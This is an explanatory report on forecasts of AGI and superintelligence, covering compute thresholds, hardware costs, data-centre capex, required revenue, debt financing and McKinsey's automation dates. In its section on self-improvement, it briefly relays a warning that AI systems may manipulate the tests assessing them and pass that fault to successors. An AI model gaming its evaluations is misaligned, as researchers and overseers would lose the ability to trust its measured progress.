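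That fall is plausible if present trends continue. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI chips' computing performance per dollar has risen by about 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the cost of a given amount of computing would fall from $900 billion to $200 billion in 3.8 years, by the middle of 2030. At 25 per cent a year, it would take until 2033. The press accounts differ on the date, as 新浪网 reports that the bank expects the cost to reach $200 billion by 2030, while Interfax reports that it expects this "in the 2030s".

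Electricity use would fall more slowly than the price of computing. Heffernan puts the growth in energy efficiency at 34 per cent a year, so by mid-2030 the same run would still need nearly 9 GW. Faster chips also don't make transformers and power stations cheaper, so the lower price is harder to reach if it includes the cluster's power equipment.

### How far the date moves

The assumptions used to estimate the hardware's cost can also produce a date for AGI. The calculation starts from Grok 4 in July 2025, and 10³⁰ FLOP is about eleven doublings above that model's training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, laboratories reach 10³⁰ FLOP after 4.7 years, in early 2030. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, they reach it after 8.3 years, in late 2033. The table shows the year in which the largest training run would reach various thresholds at each growth rate.

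| Compute assumed for AGI | Growth of 5 times a year | Growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2030 | 2033 |
| 10³² FLOP | 2033 | 2038 |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 2035 | 2043 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 2038 | 2048 |

Each extra factor of ten in the threshold adds 1.4 years at the faster rate and 2.5 years at the slower one. One attraction of the method is that misjudging the compute AGI needs by a factor of a hundred would shift the date by only three to five years. But the threshold could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of a hundred.

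Both growth rates come from real records, but they measure different things. Compute for the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the leading AI supercomputers have become about 2.5 times as fast each year. Heffernan also relays Epoch AI's breakdown of growth since 2018. Each year, the number of chips in a cluster grew to about 1.7 times what it had been, chips became 1.4 times as fast, and training runs became 1.5 times as long. Multiplying the three gives 3.6, which is less than five because the breakdown also covers an earlier period. Leaving out the longer runs gives 2.4, close to the supercomputers' growth rate.

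This matters for Deutsche Bank's scenario because runs cannot keep getting longer. A three-month run that lengthened by 1.5 times a year would last about 20 months after 4.7 years. A run that long would end on old chips, and a competitor that started later with new ones could finish first. The bank assumes a four-month run. With the length fixed, 2.5 times a year is probably the better guide to future growth, and at that rate runs would reach 10³⁰ in 2033. Reaching it by 2030 would require companies to build large clusters considerably faster than they have been.

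Better training methods could bring the date forward again, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If, for example, they halved the requirement every year, hardware growth of 2.5 times a year would have the same effect as fivefold growth, and a laboratory would reach the equivalent of 10³⁰ in early 2030. With the same yearly halving and fivefold hardware growth, it would get there in autumn 2028.

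Deutsche Bank's own evidence suggests that such gains are large, because cheaper chips can explain only a small part of the thirteenfold yearly fall in the price of AI. According to Wallstreetcn, the bank calculates that the price of AI fell as much in five years as the price of computing power did in sixty. These are prices for using a model, though, and companies often cut them by training a small model to imitate a large one. Someone has to train the large model first, so the compute needed to reach a new level of ability has probably not fallen nearly as fast.

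### Where the threshold comes from

The bank assumes its threshold of 10³⁰ FLOP, and the press accounts don't include a derivation. Thresholds of this kind became common after Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). Nobody has built an AGI, so Cotra used the human brain, the only system known to have general intelligence, to estimate how much computing one might take.

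Cotra began with an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches the age of thirty in about a billion (10⁹) seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. That would be enough if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. At the other extreme, a machine might need as much computation as all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of her estimates lay between these extremes. Several were extrapolated from the training that existing neural networks needed to the amount that a network of roughly the brain's capacity would need.

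Cotra weighted the estimates and combined them with forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and higher spending to get a probability of transformative AI for each year, with a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold for transformative AI to systems that could automate enough AI research to speed everything else up, and partly because she had become less convinced that models would need training on very long tasks.

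The range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ spans seventeen factors of ten. Crossing it would take 24 years if compute grew fivefold a year, and 43 years if it grew by a factor of 2.5. Grok 4 used about 500 times the compute at the bottom of the range, but few people would say it can do most cognitive work as well as a person. Machines so far evidently learn much less efficiently than children, and the comparison with the brain doesn't show how much less.

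Deutsche Bank's 10³⁰ is in the lower half of the range. One way to make sense of it is through the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that a model makes the best use of its compute when it trains on about twenty tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so

10³⁰ = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters).

The solution is about 90 trillion parameters, which is close to common estimates of the number of connections between neurons in a human brain. A parameter is far simpler than one of these connections, so the match may be a coincidence. But it shows why people who base their estimates on the brain often arrive at a similar number.

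Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computers work so differently that the number of operations one uses is almost no guide to how many the other needs. Defenders can reply that a wide range is better than no estimate, and that Cotra stated her uncertainty openly by spreading probability across it, but this does not justify a bank in taking one number from the range. Cox and Azhar's hardware figures are accurate to within perhaps 20 or 30 per cent for a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, but the run an AGI needs could be a thousand times larger or smaller.

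### Data, chips and electricity

A company with enough money would still need enough training data. By the rule of twenty tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP needs about 1,800 trillion tokens. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens. Deutsche Bank expects high-quality public text to run out between 2026 and 2032, according to 新浪网. Laboratories can repeat the text, add video, or use synthetic data written by AI systems. The bank accepts that synthetic data eases the shortage, but the data must be checked for reliability, and the bank regards this checking as the new scarce resource.

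Building the cluster also depends on industries that expand slowly. Some transformers take three years to deliver, so a company planning to switch on a very large site at the start of 2030 might have to order them by the end of 2026. Interfax reports that Cox expects the scarce assets in a world of superintelligence to be those that more computing cannot supply, such as electricity, land, steel and permits. These shortages would begin well before superintelligence if an AGI cluster needed 26 GW. Even without such a project, Morgan Stanley forecasts an American shortfall of 9 to 18 GW of power for data centres through 2028.

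Patel disagrees about electricity. He expects America to be able to supply enough power and thinks the main constraint by 2030 will be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. If he is right, a forecaster who counts planned power stations will overestimate how much compute laboratories can have in 2030. Morgan Stanley describes developers partly getting around a slow grid by installing gas turbines and fuel cells and converting Bitcoin mines, but there is no comparable way around a shortage of ASML's machines.

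Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will together invest nearly $800 billion in 2026, and perhaps more than $1 trillion a year around 2030. A $900 billion cluster would cost more than the five companies will invest in 2026. A $200 billion cluster would cost up to a fifth of their annual investment in 2030, which a single company or a partnership could conceivably afford if revenue can support it.

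### Limits on self-improvement

People who expect superintelligence by 2030 usually assume that AI will do its own research. According to Lichtenberg, Morgan Stanley cites Jimmy Ba, who suggested that AI could begin improving itself in a loop as early as the first half of 2027. Deutsche Bank considers such a loop essential for superintelligence but thinks the time experiments take, the need for people to verify results, and limits on how fast factories can make chips would slow it down.

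Simple arithmetic shows why experiments matter so much. Suppose that a research project spends 60 per cent of its time on thinking and programming and 40 per cent waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and programming a thousand times as fast, the project takes

0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.4

of the time it took before, so research speeds up by only 2.5 times. In Schmidt's example, a company switches on a million artificial researchers, but all of them would need the same chips to test their ideas.

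But better researchers could choose better experiments, test ideas on small models first and abandon failures sooner. If they needed only half as many experiments, the speed-up in the example would double to about five. Experiments would still set the limit, but nobody knows how few of them a very capable researcher would need. The size of the speed-up depends on that number, which AI companies can measure internally but outsiders mostly can't.

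The need to verify AI's work is a weaker objection than the bank suggests, at least for AI research. According to The Tribune's *AI cost savings may be offset by rising verification expenses*, Cox and Azhar expect AI to advance faster in fields where a machine can check the answer, such as mathematics, than in medicine, engineering or law, where experts have to check it. Much of AI research is like mathematics in this respect, because a computer can measure whether a new method lowers a model's loss or makes its training cheaper. AI could therefore improve quickly at those tasks even while doctors still checked its work in hospitals.

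But Cox and Azhar also warn that AI systems may find ways to manipulate the tests that assess them. This problem is more serious for self-improvement, because a system that learns to get high scores without doing the task well would pass the fault on to its successors, and researchers might not notice until they had used a lot of compute. They would probably then add human checks, which would slow the loop again.

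Chip production is the firmest limit the bank identifies. An AI system might design a better chip in an afternoon, but a factory still needs months to make it, and a new factory takes years to build. Software can improve without new chips, so anyone who expects recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence within a year or two has to believe that software alone can produce most of the gains.

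### "By 2030" and "may never arrive"

Some press accounts present the Deutsche Bank report as predicting superintelligence by 2030, and others present it as ruling superintelligence out. Both go further than the bank did. Interfax opens its article with a prediction, but the passages it then quotes are conditional. Cox describes what a world with superintelligence would be like and writes that "in that case" it would mark a break with the existing order. The article later reports that superintelligence may never appear.

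United Daily News has a similar inconsistency in the opposite direction. It opens by saying that superintelligence may never arrive, but three paragraphs later it reports the bank's basic view as being that speed limits make superintelligence impossible. Speed limits alone could not establish that, because a system can have a maximum speed and still think much faster than any person, just as aircraft have a maximum speed and still fly faster than birds. The argument makes more sense if it is about how fast AI can improve, which experiments and chip factories do limit.

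The accounts that describe the bank's base case fit the quoted text best. Wallstreetcn reports that Deutsche Bank does not predict superintelligence and that in its base case AI remains economically important without any sudden break. 新浪网 reports that the case for investing in AI does not depend on superintelligence. In a sentence quoted by The Tribune, Cox and Azhar write that companies need not wait for "nebulous superintelligence" to earn identifiable returns. They would be unlikely to call it nebulous if they expected it within four years.

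Deutsche Bank's base case does not include superintelligence, but the bank may still give it a substantial chance, and no outlet reports the probability. The report mentions 2030 as the date for superintelligence in the San Francisco Consensus, a view the bank describes but doubts. The bank's own calculation also gives 2030, as roughly the year when the equipment for a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP might cost $200 billion. That calculation concerns AGI. *From AGI to ASI* treats superintelligence as a further stage beyond human-level AGI, and Deutsche Bank offers no compute estimate for that stage.

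## The spending and revenue that the forecasts assume

Any AGI date calculated from computing power assumes that somebody will pay for the computers. Banks and consultancies know this subject well because they lend to the builders, advise them and value their shares. They estimate spending by starting from things an analyst can count, such as chips and megawatts. Their estimates of the revenue needed to justify that spending are harder to compare because they use different assumptions and don't all measure the same thing.

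### How analysts project capital expenditure

The simplest method is to add up company guidance, the spending plans that executives give shareholders with their quarterly results. Guidance rarely covers more than about a year, and analysts extrapolate the rest, so a small change in plans can change the long-range total a lot. Goldman Sachs expected the big technology companies to invest $4.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, then raised this to $5.3 trillion after a single round of results in 2026. In June 2026 JPMorgan raised its estimate of worldwide AI capital spending through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). JPMorgan expected the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, to spend $650 billion in 2026 and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027. Other estimates for 2026 are nearly $800 billion, probably because they include different companies or later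 guidance.

Analysts can also start from chip orders, or from the factories that have to fill them. In *A Tale of Two AIs* (2025), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, noted that TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, had raised its revenue by 50 per cent since 2022 but its capex by only 10 per cent. Hyperscalers cannot spend their budgets on schedule if TSMC lacks the capacity to make the chips. A third method is to list the data centres that companies have announced and estimate when each will open. An average AI data centre takes about two years to build, but Cahn expected many to fall behind in 2026 because of shortages of generators, cooling units and skilled workers. He suggested watching for companies storing new chips because the buildings weren't ready.

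Morgan Stanley's widely quoted forecast of $2.9 trillion starts from electricity. Patkar, Tyler and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, expect the world's data centres to grow from 56 gigawatts of capacity in 2023 to 188 in 2028. They multiply each year's new capacity by a cost per megawatt. In 2028, for example, they expect America to add 17,014 megawatts for generative AI. Buildings, cooling and networking cost $12 million a megawatt, and chips and servers cost $13.7 million, so the bill is

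17,014 × ($12 million + $13.7 million) ≈ $437 billion.

Across all regions, annual spending rises from about $490 billion in 2025 to $920 billion in 2028. About $2.5 trillion of the four-year sum is for AI and the rest for ordinary computing. The bank counts each cost in the year the data centre opens, although the builder spends some of the money earlier. It also leaves out new power infrastructure, which it thinks could cost at least another $300 billion. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, nevertheless lists power infrastructure among the things the $2.9 trillion covers.

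The cost per megawatt is the number most likely to be wrong. Patkar and colleagues expected the cost of chips and servers to fall from $19.2 million per megawatt in 2024 to $13.7 million in 2028. But Bernstein's prices for Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks come to about $32 million per megawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the total cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, according to The Information, while Morgan Stanley's model assumes less than $30 billion. The newer chips do far more computing per megawatt, so higher spending per gigawatt need not mean that computing is getting more expensive. But a forecaster cannot convert a capex total into training compute without knowing which chips the money will buy.

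A shortage of electricity may stop companies from using everything they buy. According to Lichtenberg, Morgan Stanley's projected American shortfall of 9 to 18 gigawatts through 2028 is 12 to 25 per cent of what the data centres will need. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* gives a similar figure for demand, 74 gigawatts, but a shortfall of about 49 gigawatts in access to power. The smaller shortfall is a net figure, so it probably allows for the power that developers find outside the grid. A forecaster who used the larger figure would conclude that two-thirds of the planned capacity had no power. Patkar and colleagues expect developers to build abroad what they cannot power in America. If they are right, even a real shortage would move some computing abroad without cancelling it.

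### The revenue needed to earn a return

Required revenue is the yearly sales that would earn a chosen return on a given investment. Suppose a company spends C on equipment that lasts n years, and its investors want a return of r a year. A dollar that arrives t years from now is worth 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t today. The equipment therefore has to bring in enough each year for the discounted payments to add up to C:

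yearly capital cost = C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

This covers both the loss of the equipment's value and the investors' return. The company also has to pay for electricity, staff and other running costs. The share of sales left after those costs is its margin before depreciation, so

required revenue = yearly capital cost ÷ margin before depreciation.

At a 10 per cent return and a 60 per cent margin, $1 trillion of equipment that lasts six years has a capital cost of about $230 billion a year and requires about $380 billion in annual revenue. If the equipment lasts only three years, the capital cost rises to about $400 billion a year and the required revenue to about $670 billion. Halving the equipment's life therefore adds nearly $290 billion a year to the required revenue, while raising the return from 10 to 15 per cent on six-year equipment adds less than $60 billion.

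Chips can lose their earning power long before they break. In 2024 Cahn pointed out that Nvidia's B100 would offer 2.5 times the performance of the previous chip for 25 per cent more money, or twice the performance per dollar. Leaving aside electricity, the owner of an older chip would have to halve the rental price to compete. Idle time also reduces earnings, and a chip that works half as many hours has to earn twice as much per hour to bring in the same revenue. PIMCO, a bond fund manager, warns that many optimistic scenarios assume rates of use that nobody has yet observed on a large scale.

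Buildings last much longer than chips, so a careful calculation treats them separately. Morgan Stanley's AI spending total consists of about $1.4 trillion for chips and servers and $1 trillion for buildings and other equipment. Suppose the buildings last twenty years, investors want a 10 per cent annual return, and the margin is about 70 per cent, which is the bank's estimate for generative AI. The required revenue is then about $640 billion a year if the chips last six years and $990 billion if they last three. The bank's share analysts expected generative AI revenue to exceed $1 trillion by 2028, which would be enough in both cases, but only just if the chips last three years. Revenue was only $45 billion in 2024, so it would have to more than double every year for four years. Software firms and AI laboratories would also keep some of it for their own costs and profits, leaving less for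 the data centres' owners.

### Four published calculations

Sequoia Capital's *AI's $600B Question*, which Cahn wrote in 2024, uses the least arithmetic. He doubled the forecast run rate of Nvidia's sales, because chips make up about half the cost of owning a data centre. He doubled it again to give the businesses that rent the chips a 50 per cent gross margin. His result of $600 billion implies a run rate of $150 billion. He allowed for roughly $100 billion of AI revenue, which he called generous, and that left a $500 billion shortfall. OpenAI, by far the largest seller of AI at the time, had revenue of $3.4 billion.

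Cahn's method gives the revenue that one year's spending must eventually bring in. If companies spend the same amount every year, they also need that much revenue every year. The method does not include a return on investors' money, and it does not require an estimate of how long the chips last.

Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) extrapolates the growth in demand for computing to 200 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Meeting that demand would take about $500 billion of capex a year. Bain assumes that cloud companies can sustainably invest $1 for every $4 of revenue, so they would need $2 trillion of annual revenue. It then supposes that companies move all the computing they run themselves to the cloud, use AI to save about 20 per cent of their budgets for sales, marketing, customer support and research, and reinvest all of those savings. Revenue would still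 fall $800 billion short.

Both assumptions are generous, because firms might keep the savings as profit, or competition might force them to cut prices. The one-to-four ratio, however, is strict, because it describes cloud companies that also pay for research, sales staff and taxes. A business could therefore fall short of $2 trillion and still earn a return on its data centres. Bain says somebody would have to generate the $800 billion in revenue, and that new AI products might help. Edwards (2025), in *The AI boom is unsustainable unless tech spending goes ‘parabolic’*, turned this into a forecast that AI won't generate enough revenue.

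JPMorgan's figure, which looks much easier to reach, is best read on its own as a minimum. In November 2025 the bank wrote that a 10 per cent return on its modelled AI investments through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", or $34.72 a month from every iPhone user, according to Tom's Hardware. The investments come to about $5 trillion, so a 10 per cent return would take $500 billion a year, or 77 per cent of the revenue. That would leave 23 per cent for running costs and nothing to replace worn-out chips. Even with no running costs, revenue of $650 billion would earn 10 per cent only if the equipment lasted more than fifteen years. JPMorgan may have accounted for replacements elsewhere in its model.

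The bank's fund management arm, J.P. Morgan Asset Management, repeated the number but changed its meaning. It says that a 10 per cent return "on current AI investments" could require $650 billion a year in revenue, and a few lines later it cites $533 billion as the hyperscalers' capex for 2026. A reader could easily conclude that the revenue would pay for one year's building, but the original calculation covered all the building through 2030.

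HSBC examined whether one customer, OpenAI, could pay its bills. It expected OpenAI's annual revenue to grow by about 60 per cent a year, from the $20 billion that OpenAI expected for 2025 to more than $213 billion by 2030, according to investingLive (2025). Over the same period, HSBC put OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs at $792 billion, including $620 billion of data-centre rent. OpenAI would still have spent more cash than it earned by 2030, leaving a shortfall that HSBC put at $207 billion, according to Fortune (2025). To cover it, OpenAI would have to borrow, sell shares or find more revenue.

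A growing company can need outside money for years and still reward its investors, so a funding gap doesn't imply a loss on the investment. According to Bisnow, HSBC's analysts also wrote that they did not know how far OpenAI could adjust its commitments. The gap is 26 per cent of the infrastructure costs, so OpenAI could close it by cancelling or postponing about a quarter of the computing, if this didn't reduce its revenue.

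The last column of the table applies the formula to each spending figure, assuming a 10 per cent return, equipment that lasts six years and a 60 per cent margin. A company that invests the same sum every year eventually has six years' purchases of equipment running at once, and each year's purchase has to earn its yearly payment. JPMorgan's figure is a total, so the formula applies to it directly.

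| Calculation | Spending | Main assumptions | Published result | Revenue by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital, 2024 | $300 billion a year | Chips are half the cost; 50% gross margin; no return on capital | $600 billion | About $690 billion a year |
| Bain, 2025 | $500 billion a year | Sales must be four times capex | $2 trillion a year by 2030 | About $1.1 trillion a year |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | About $5 trillion through 2030 | 10% return in perpetuity | $650 billion a year | About $1.9 trillion a year |
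| HSBC, 2025 | $792 billion by OpenAI to 2030 | OpenAI's revenue passes $213 billion | $207 billion funding gap | Does not apply |

The investment JPMorgan forecasts would need the most revenue of all, although the bank's published figure of $650 billion is only a third of Bain's $2 trillion. If half of the $5 trillion went on buildings that last twenty years, the requirement would fall to about $1.4 trillion, still more than twice what the bank published. The gap between the published figures mostly reflects accounting choices, so it doesn't show that JPMorgan is the more optimistic forecaster.

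### How a revenue shortfall moves the date

Revenue from today's AI helps to pay for the next round of computing power, so a shortfall delays any date that depends on that computing power. In the earlier calculation for Deutsche Bank's threshold, the largest training run had to grow 2,000-fold from July 2025 to reach 10³⁰ FLOP. Its growth depends on how much more a laboratory spends each year and how much more computing each dollar buys. If spending on the largest cluster rises by 70 per cent a year, about the increase JPMorgan expects in hyperscaler capex between 2026 and 2027, and computing per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent, compute grows

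1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5 times a year

and reaches the threshold in 2033. Now suppose that revenue disappoints and spending stops rising at the end of 2028. Only the improvement in chips is left, compute grows 1.49-fold a year, and the date slips to late 2039. Nobody has to cut spending for this to happen. A budget that stays at its 2028 level is enough to cost more than six years.

The real delay would probably be shorter. A laboratory with disappointing sales could move chips from serving customers to training. Computing prices would fall in a glut, and Cahn argued in 2024 that this would help start-ups but hurt investors. Better training methods would also keep reducing the compute required. All of these would help a laboratory do more with the same budget, but a forecaster who has already assumed rapid efficiency gains can't count those gains again.

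Companies can also keep spending for some time without adequate returns. In Goldman Sachs' *The AI Investment Boom* (2026), Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, recalls predicting in 2024 that hyperscalers would cut capex if their shares underperformed for long. The shares did underperform, but the companies raised capex, which he attributes to fear of missing out. Analysts therefore shouldn't expect poor returns in one year to stop spending on computing the next, or try to forecast the month when shareholders will lose patience.

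Low revenue doesn't necessarily mean AI is weak, either. George Lee, who co-heads the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, suggests in the same conversation that competition may pass the benefits on to consumers. If every bank cuts its costs with the same AI, none gains a lasting advantage. A laboratory could build something close to AGI and still struggle to charge enough for it if several rivals had done the same.

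### Assuming AGI to pay for AGI

Lee expects AI companies to spend $7 trillion to $8 trillion. He thinks the existing profits AI could capture across all industries would not be a sufficient payoff, so AI has to create new economic activity. People who believe AGI is close can answer that a machine able to do most cognitive work would create plenty, but this makes their argument circular. It predicts AGI by 2030 because companies can afford the computing, and it assumes they can afford the computing because AGI will have brought in enormous revenue.

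The circle breaks if each generation of AI earns enough to finance the next one before anybody reaches AGI. Lee offers some evidence for this, which is that the independent AI laboratories together took about three years to reach a level of revenue that took the cloud companies at least fifteen. Covello agrees that these are the fastest-growing companies in American corporate history, but says that the profits have gone to chip makers while many of their customers lose more money on AI than they did two years ago. His test is whether the firms that adopt AI make or save money from it. Fast-growing sales only partly meet that test, since a laboratory that sells below cost still needs someone else to pay for its next cluster.

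Investors might also fund the spending without thinking AGI likely. Suppose, for illustration, that an investor sees a 20 per cent chance of AGI and $3 trillion of yearly revenue, and an 80 per cent chance of only $300 billion. Expected revenue is

0.2 × $3 trillion + 0.8 × $300 billion = $840 billion,

which exceeds the $640 billion that Morgan Stanley's data centres would need with six-year chips. The investment looks worthwhile on average, although the most likely outcome is a large loss. Companies may spend for defensive reasons as well, and Lee says that a firm which doesn't invest could be at a permanent disadvantage to its rivals. Enormous capex is therefore compatible with a board that thinks AGI will probably not arrive for decades.

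AGI also has to arrive while the equipment is still running. A company that buys chips in 2026 and keeps them for six years will retire them in 2032, so AGI in 2035 would not improve its return on them. Cahn made this point in December 2025, when he reported that opinion in Silicon Valley had moved from AGI in 2027 to the 2030s at the earliest. He wrote that the most notable risk was that today's capex would be out of date by then. In 2024, he had called it a "delusion" that AGI was coming tomorrow and everyone had to stockpile chips. In August 2026, he argued on the Big Technology Podcast that the pursuit of AGI is what keeps companies spending.

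Deutsche Bank avoids this circular reasoning because its investment case doesn't need superintelligence. But the data centres still need hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue from ordinary AI, and the bank's argument gives no reason to think that a $900 billion cluster for training an AGI would pay for itself. An investment case that relies more on ordinary products also provides less evidence about when AGI will arrive.

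In September 2025, however, the bank's own George Saravelos told clients that capex would have to stay "parabolic" to keep adding to American growth, which he considered highly unlikely, according to Edwards. Investment adds to growth only when it rises. If capex rises from $300 billion to $400 billion, it adds $100 billion to spending in the economy, but if it stays at $400 billion the next year, it adds nothing more.

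### Borrowed money

Hyperscalers initially paid for their data centres with cash from their existing businesses. Jackson and Liu (2026) report in *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* that this cash no longer covers the cost. They expect the build-out to cost about $5 trillion through 2030, with about $2 trillion of that coming from investment-grade debt (borrowing by companies that rating agencies consider unlikely to default).

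In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated how the $2.9 trillion of spending it forecast would be funded. It expected hyperscalers to pay $1.4 trillion from cash flow, leaving a gap of $1.5 trillion. Corporate bonds would supply $200 billion of that, and securities backed by data centres or their rents $150 billion. The bank assumed that 70 per cent of the remaining $1.15 trillion (about $800 billion) would come from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers, and 30 per cent from private equity, governments and other sources. Patkar and colleagues admit that such projections involve "some guesswork". The bank also expected hyperscalers to have roughly $700 billion left after capex and payments to shareholders, enough to cover about half the gap themselves.

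In the example above, a shareholder gains enormously if the 20 per cent outcome occurs, but a lender receives only the agreed interest and loses money in the likelier case. Lenders therefore need to believe that ordinary AI revenue will repay them. As the build-out relies more on debt, less of its funding depends on a belief in AGI.

Some lenders have already become more cautious. Jackson and Liu report that technology companies now pay a wider spread (the extra interest a borrower pays over government bonds) than the average investment-grade borrower, after years of paying less. J.P. Morgan Private Bank's *What could end the AI boom?* (2025) found that funding was still ample for the largest companies but that there were early doubts about the debts of a few others. According to S&P Global (2026), investment booms reverse when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of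 financing it. Wider spreads raise that cost, which brings a reversal closer even if AI revenue meets expectations.

Morgan Stanley did not expect finance to become a bottleneck in 2025. It stressed the risks of slow growth and of a sharp fall in interest rates, which would make insurance products less attractive to savers and leave insurers with less money to lend. Introducing a later discussion with executives, including two from the AI cloud companies Nebius and CoreWeave, The Information described capital rather than computing power as the main bottleneck in the build-out. Such companies would run short of capital first, because they must constantly raise money and lack a hyperscaler's profits.

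Long contracts add to the risk. Morgan Stanley describes fifteen-year data-centre leases at yields of 15 per cent, according to Lichtenberg. A tenant commits to between two and five generations of chips while knowing the cost of only the first. Cleary Gottlieb explains that hyperscalers often prefer such arrangements because they keep the borrowing off their balance sheets and protect their credit ratings. An analyst who looks only at a hyperscaler's reported debt will therefore underestimate what it has promised to pay.

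Much of the borrowing depends on one customer. OpenAI's partners had taken on about $96 billion of debt by November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), while OpenAI was still losing money and had promised to buy $1.4 trillion of energy and computing power. If it renegotiated those promises, as HSBC thought it might, the partners would still owe the money. Lenders would probably then demand more from the next borrower, even one with a better business.

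Suppliers fill some of the gap by investing in their own customers. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a $100 billion investment in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. If Nvidia puts $10 billion into a laboratory and the laboratory spends it on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales even though no new money has come from the people who use AI. The laboratory can still train a model on the chips, so the deal may bring AGI closer, and Nvidia receives shares that could be worth a great deal. But Cahn's method would multiply those sales by four to estimate the revenue that customers must eventually supply. An analyst who uses chip orders to measure demand would count Nvidia's own money as a customer's. Anyone using either method should find out how many buyers could pay without the supplier's help before extending the trend in orders to 2030.

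## Dates and growth figures built from automatable tasks

Some forecasts start from the tasks people do at work rather than from chips and budgets. Forecasters usually break each occupation into tasks, decide which ones AI can do, and add up the hours. They then use assumptions about cost and adoption to turn the total into a date or a growth rate. McKinsey and Goldman Sachs publish the best-known estimates of this kind, and PwC and Accenture also publish growth forecasts. McKinsey estimates when half of today's work will be automated, and readers can easily mistake that date for an AGI forecast.

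### How McKinsey dates the automation of work

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, divides about 850 occupations into more than 2,100 work activities. For each activity, McKinsey lists the human capabilities it requires, such as understanding language, logical reasoning, recognising emotion or fine motor control, and how good a worker has to be at each. Experts then estimate when technology will match the median person at each capability, and when it will match the top quarter of people. A machine can do the activity once it is good enough at everything the activity requires, so

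technical date of an activity = latest date among the capabilities it needs.

Suppose that handling a complaint needs language understanding, which experts date to 2027, and recognition of emotion, which they date to 2032. The technical date for handling complaints is then 2032, the later of the two. If the experts revise the date for language understanding to 2023, the date for handling complaints stays at 2032, while the date for an activity that needs only language understanding moves four years earlier.

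McKinsey then adds time for the capability to be turned into a product, for the product to become cheaper than the workers it would replace, and for firms to adopt it. It bases the speed of adoption on how long earlier technologies took to spread. It expects automation to come later in countries such as India and Mexico, where low wages make machines harder to justify. Early and late assumptions at each step produce a range of dates, with a midpoint scenario in between. McKinsey does not attach probabilities to the scenarios, so the midpoint is not a median.

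In its first results, published in 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute, the firm's research arm, estimated that half of work activities could be automated by 2055, or up to twenty years earlier or later. The 2023 report gives that earlier range as 2035 to 2070, with a midpoint of about 2053, and replaces it with 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey calls this an acceleration of roughly a decade, although the midpoint moved by only eight years and the early end of the range by five.

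The two estimates also refer to different work. The earlier one covers half the time people spent on work activities in 2016, and the later one covers half the time they spent on them in 2023. If software took over a task between those years, people spent less time on it, so it counted for less in the later estimate. The comparison may therefore understate how much sooner McKinsey now expects automation.

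Neither date depends much on future progress in AI. In 2017 McKinsey thought existing technology could already automate activities taking up half of working time, and by 2023 it had raised that estimate to between 60 and 70 per cent. Most of the time until 2045 is therefore for developing products, lowering costs and adoption. An analyst could consistently accept McKinsey's date whether they expect AGI in 2030 or never.

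### The expert judgements behind the revision

Most of the change between 2017 and 2023 came from language. McKinsey had given 2027 as the earliest year in which technology might understand language as well as the median person. In its 2023 report, it moved that date to 2023, and the experts by then thought technology had already reached that level. The revision had large effects because activities that take up a quarter of all working time require this capability. The share of work in managing and developing talent that technology could automate rose from 16 to 49 per cent, while the share for physical work changed much less.

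McKinsey's summary attributes these assessments to experts but does not give their number. Surveys of AI researchers usually report the number of respondents, so readers can judge how much a few unusual answers might have affected the results. McKinsey also interprets the smaller gap between its early and late scenarios, compared with 2017, as a sign of greater confidence. That may be right, but the experts had all just seen ChatGPT, and a shared surprise is likely to shift people's views in the same direction.

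The experts' most important judgements are now about when machines will gain emotional understanding and dexterity, because much of the remaining work cannot be automated without them. By their own later account, the experts' predicted dates for language were at least four years too late. Their dates for these two capabilities could be as wrong, in either direction.

Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) updated the estimate for the United States in *Agents, robots, and us*. They find that existing technologies, including some that work only in a laboratory, could automate 57 per cent of working hours. Agents account for 44 points and robots for 13, but the report uses "agents" broadly for any machine that does nonphysical work and "robots" for any that does physical work. A separate edition from the McKinsey Global Institute puts the share at 58 per cent across ten European countries.

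The 60 to 70 per cent from 2023 was a worldwide estimate, while the 57 per cent is for America in the late scenario, so the lower figure does not mean that machines have become less capable. The early scenario gives 65 per cent. Both scenarios are about technology that already exists, so the eight-point gap comes from differences in experts' estimates of what machines can do today.

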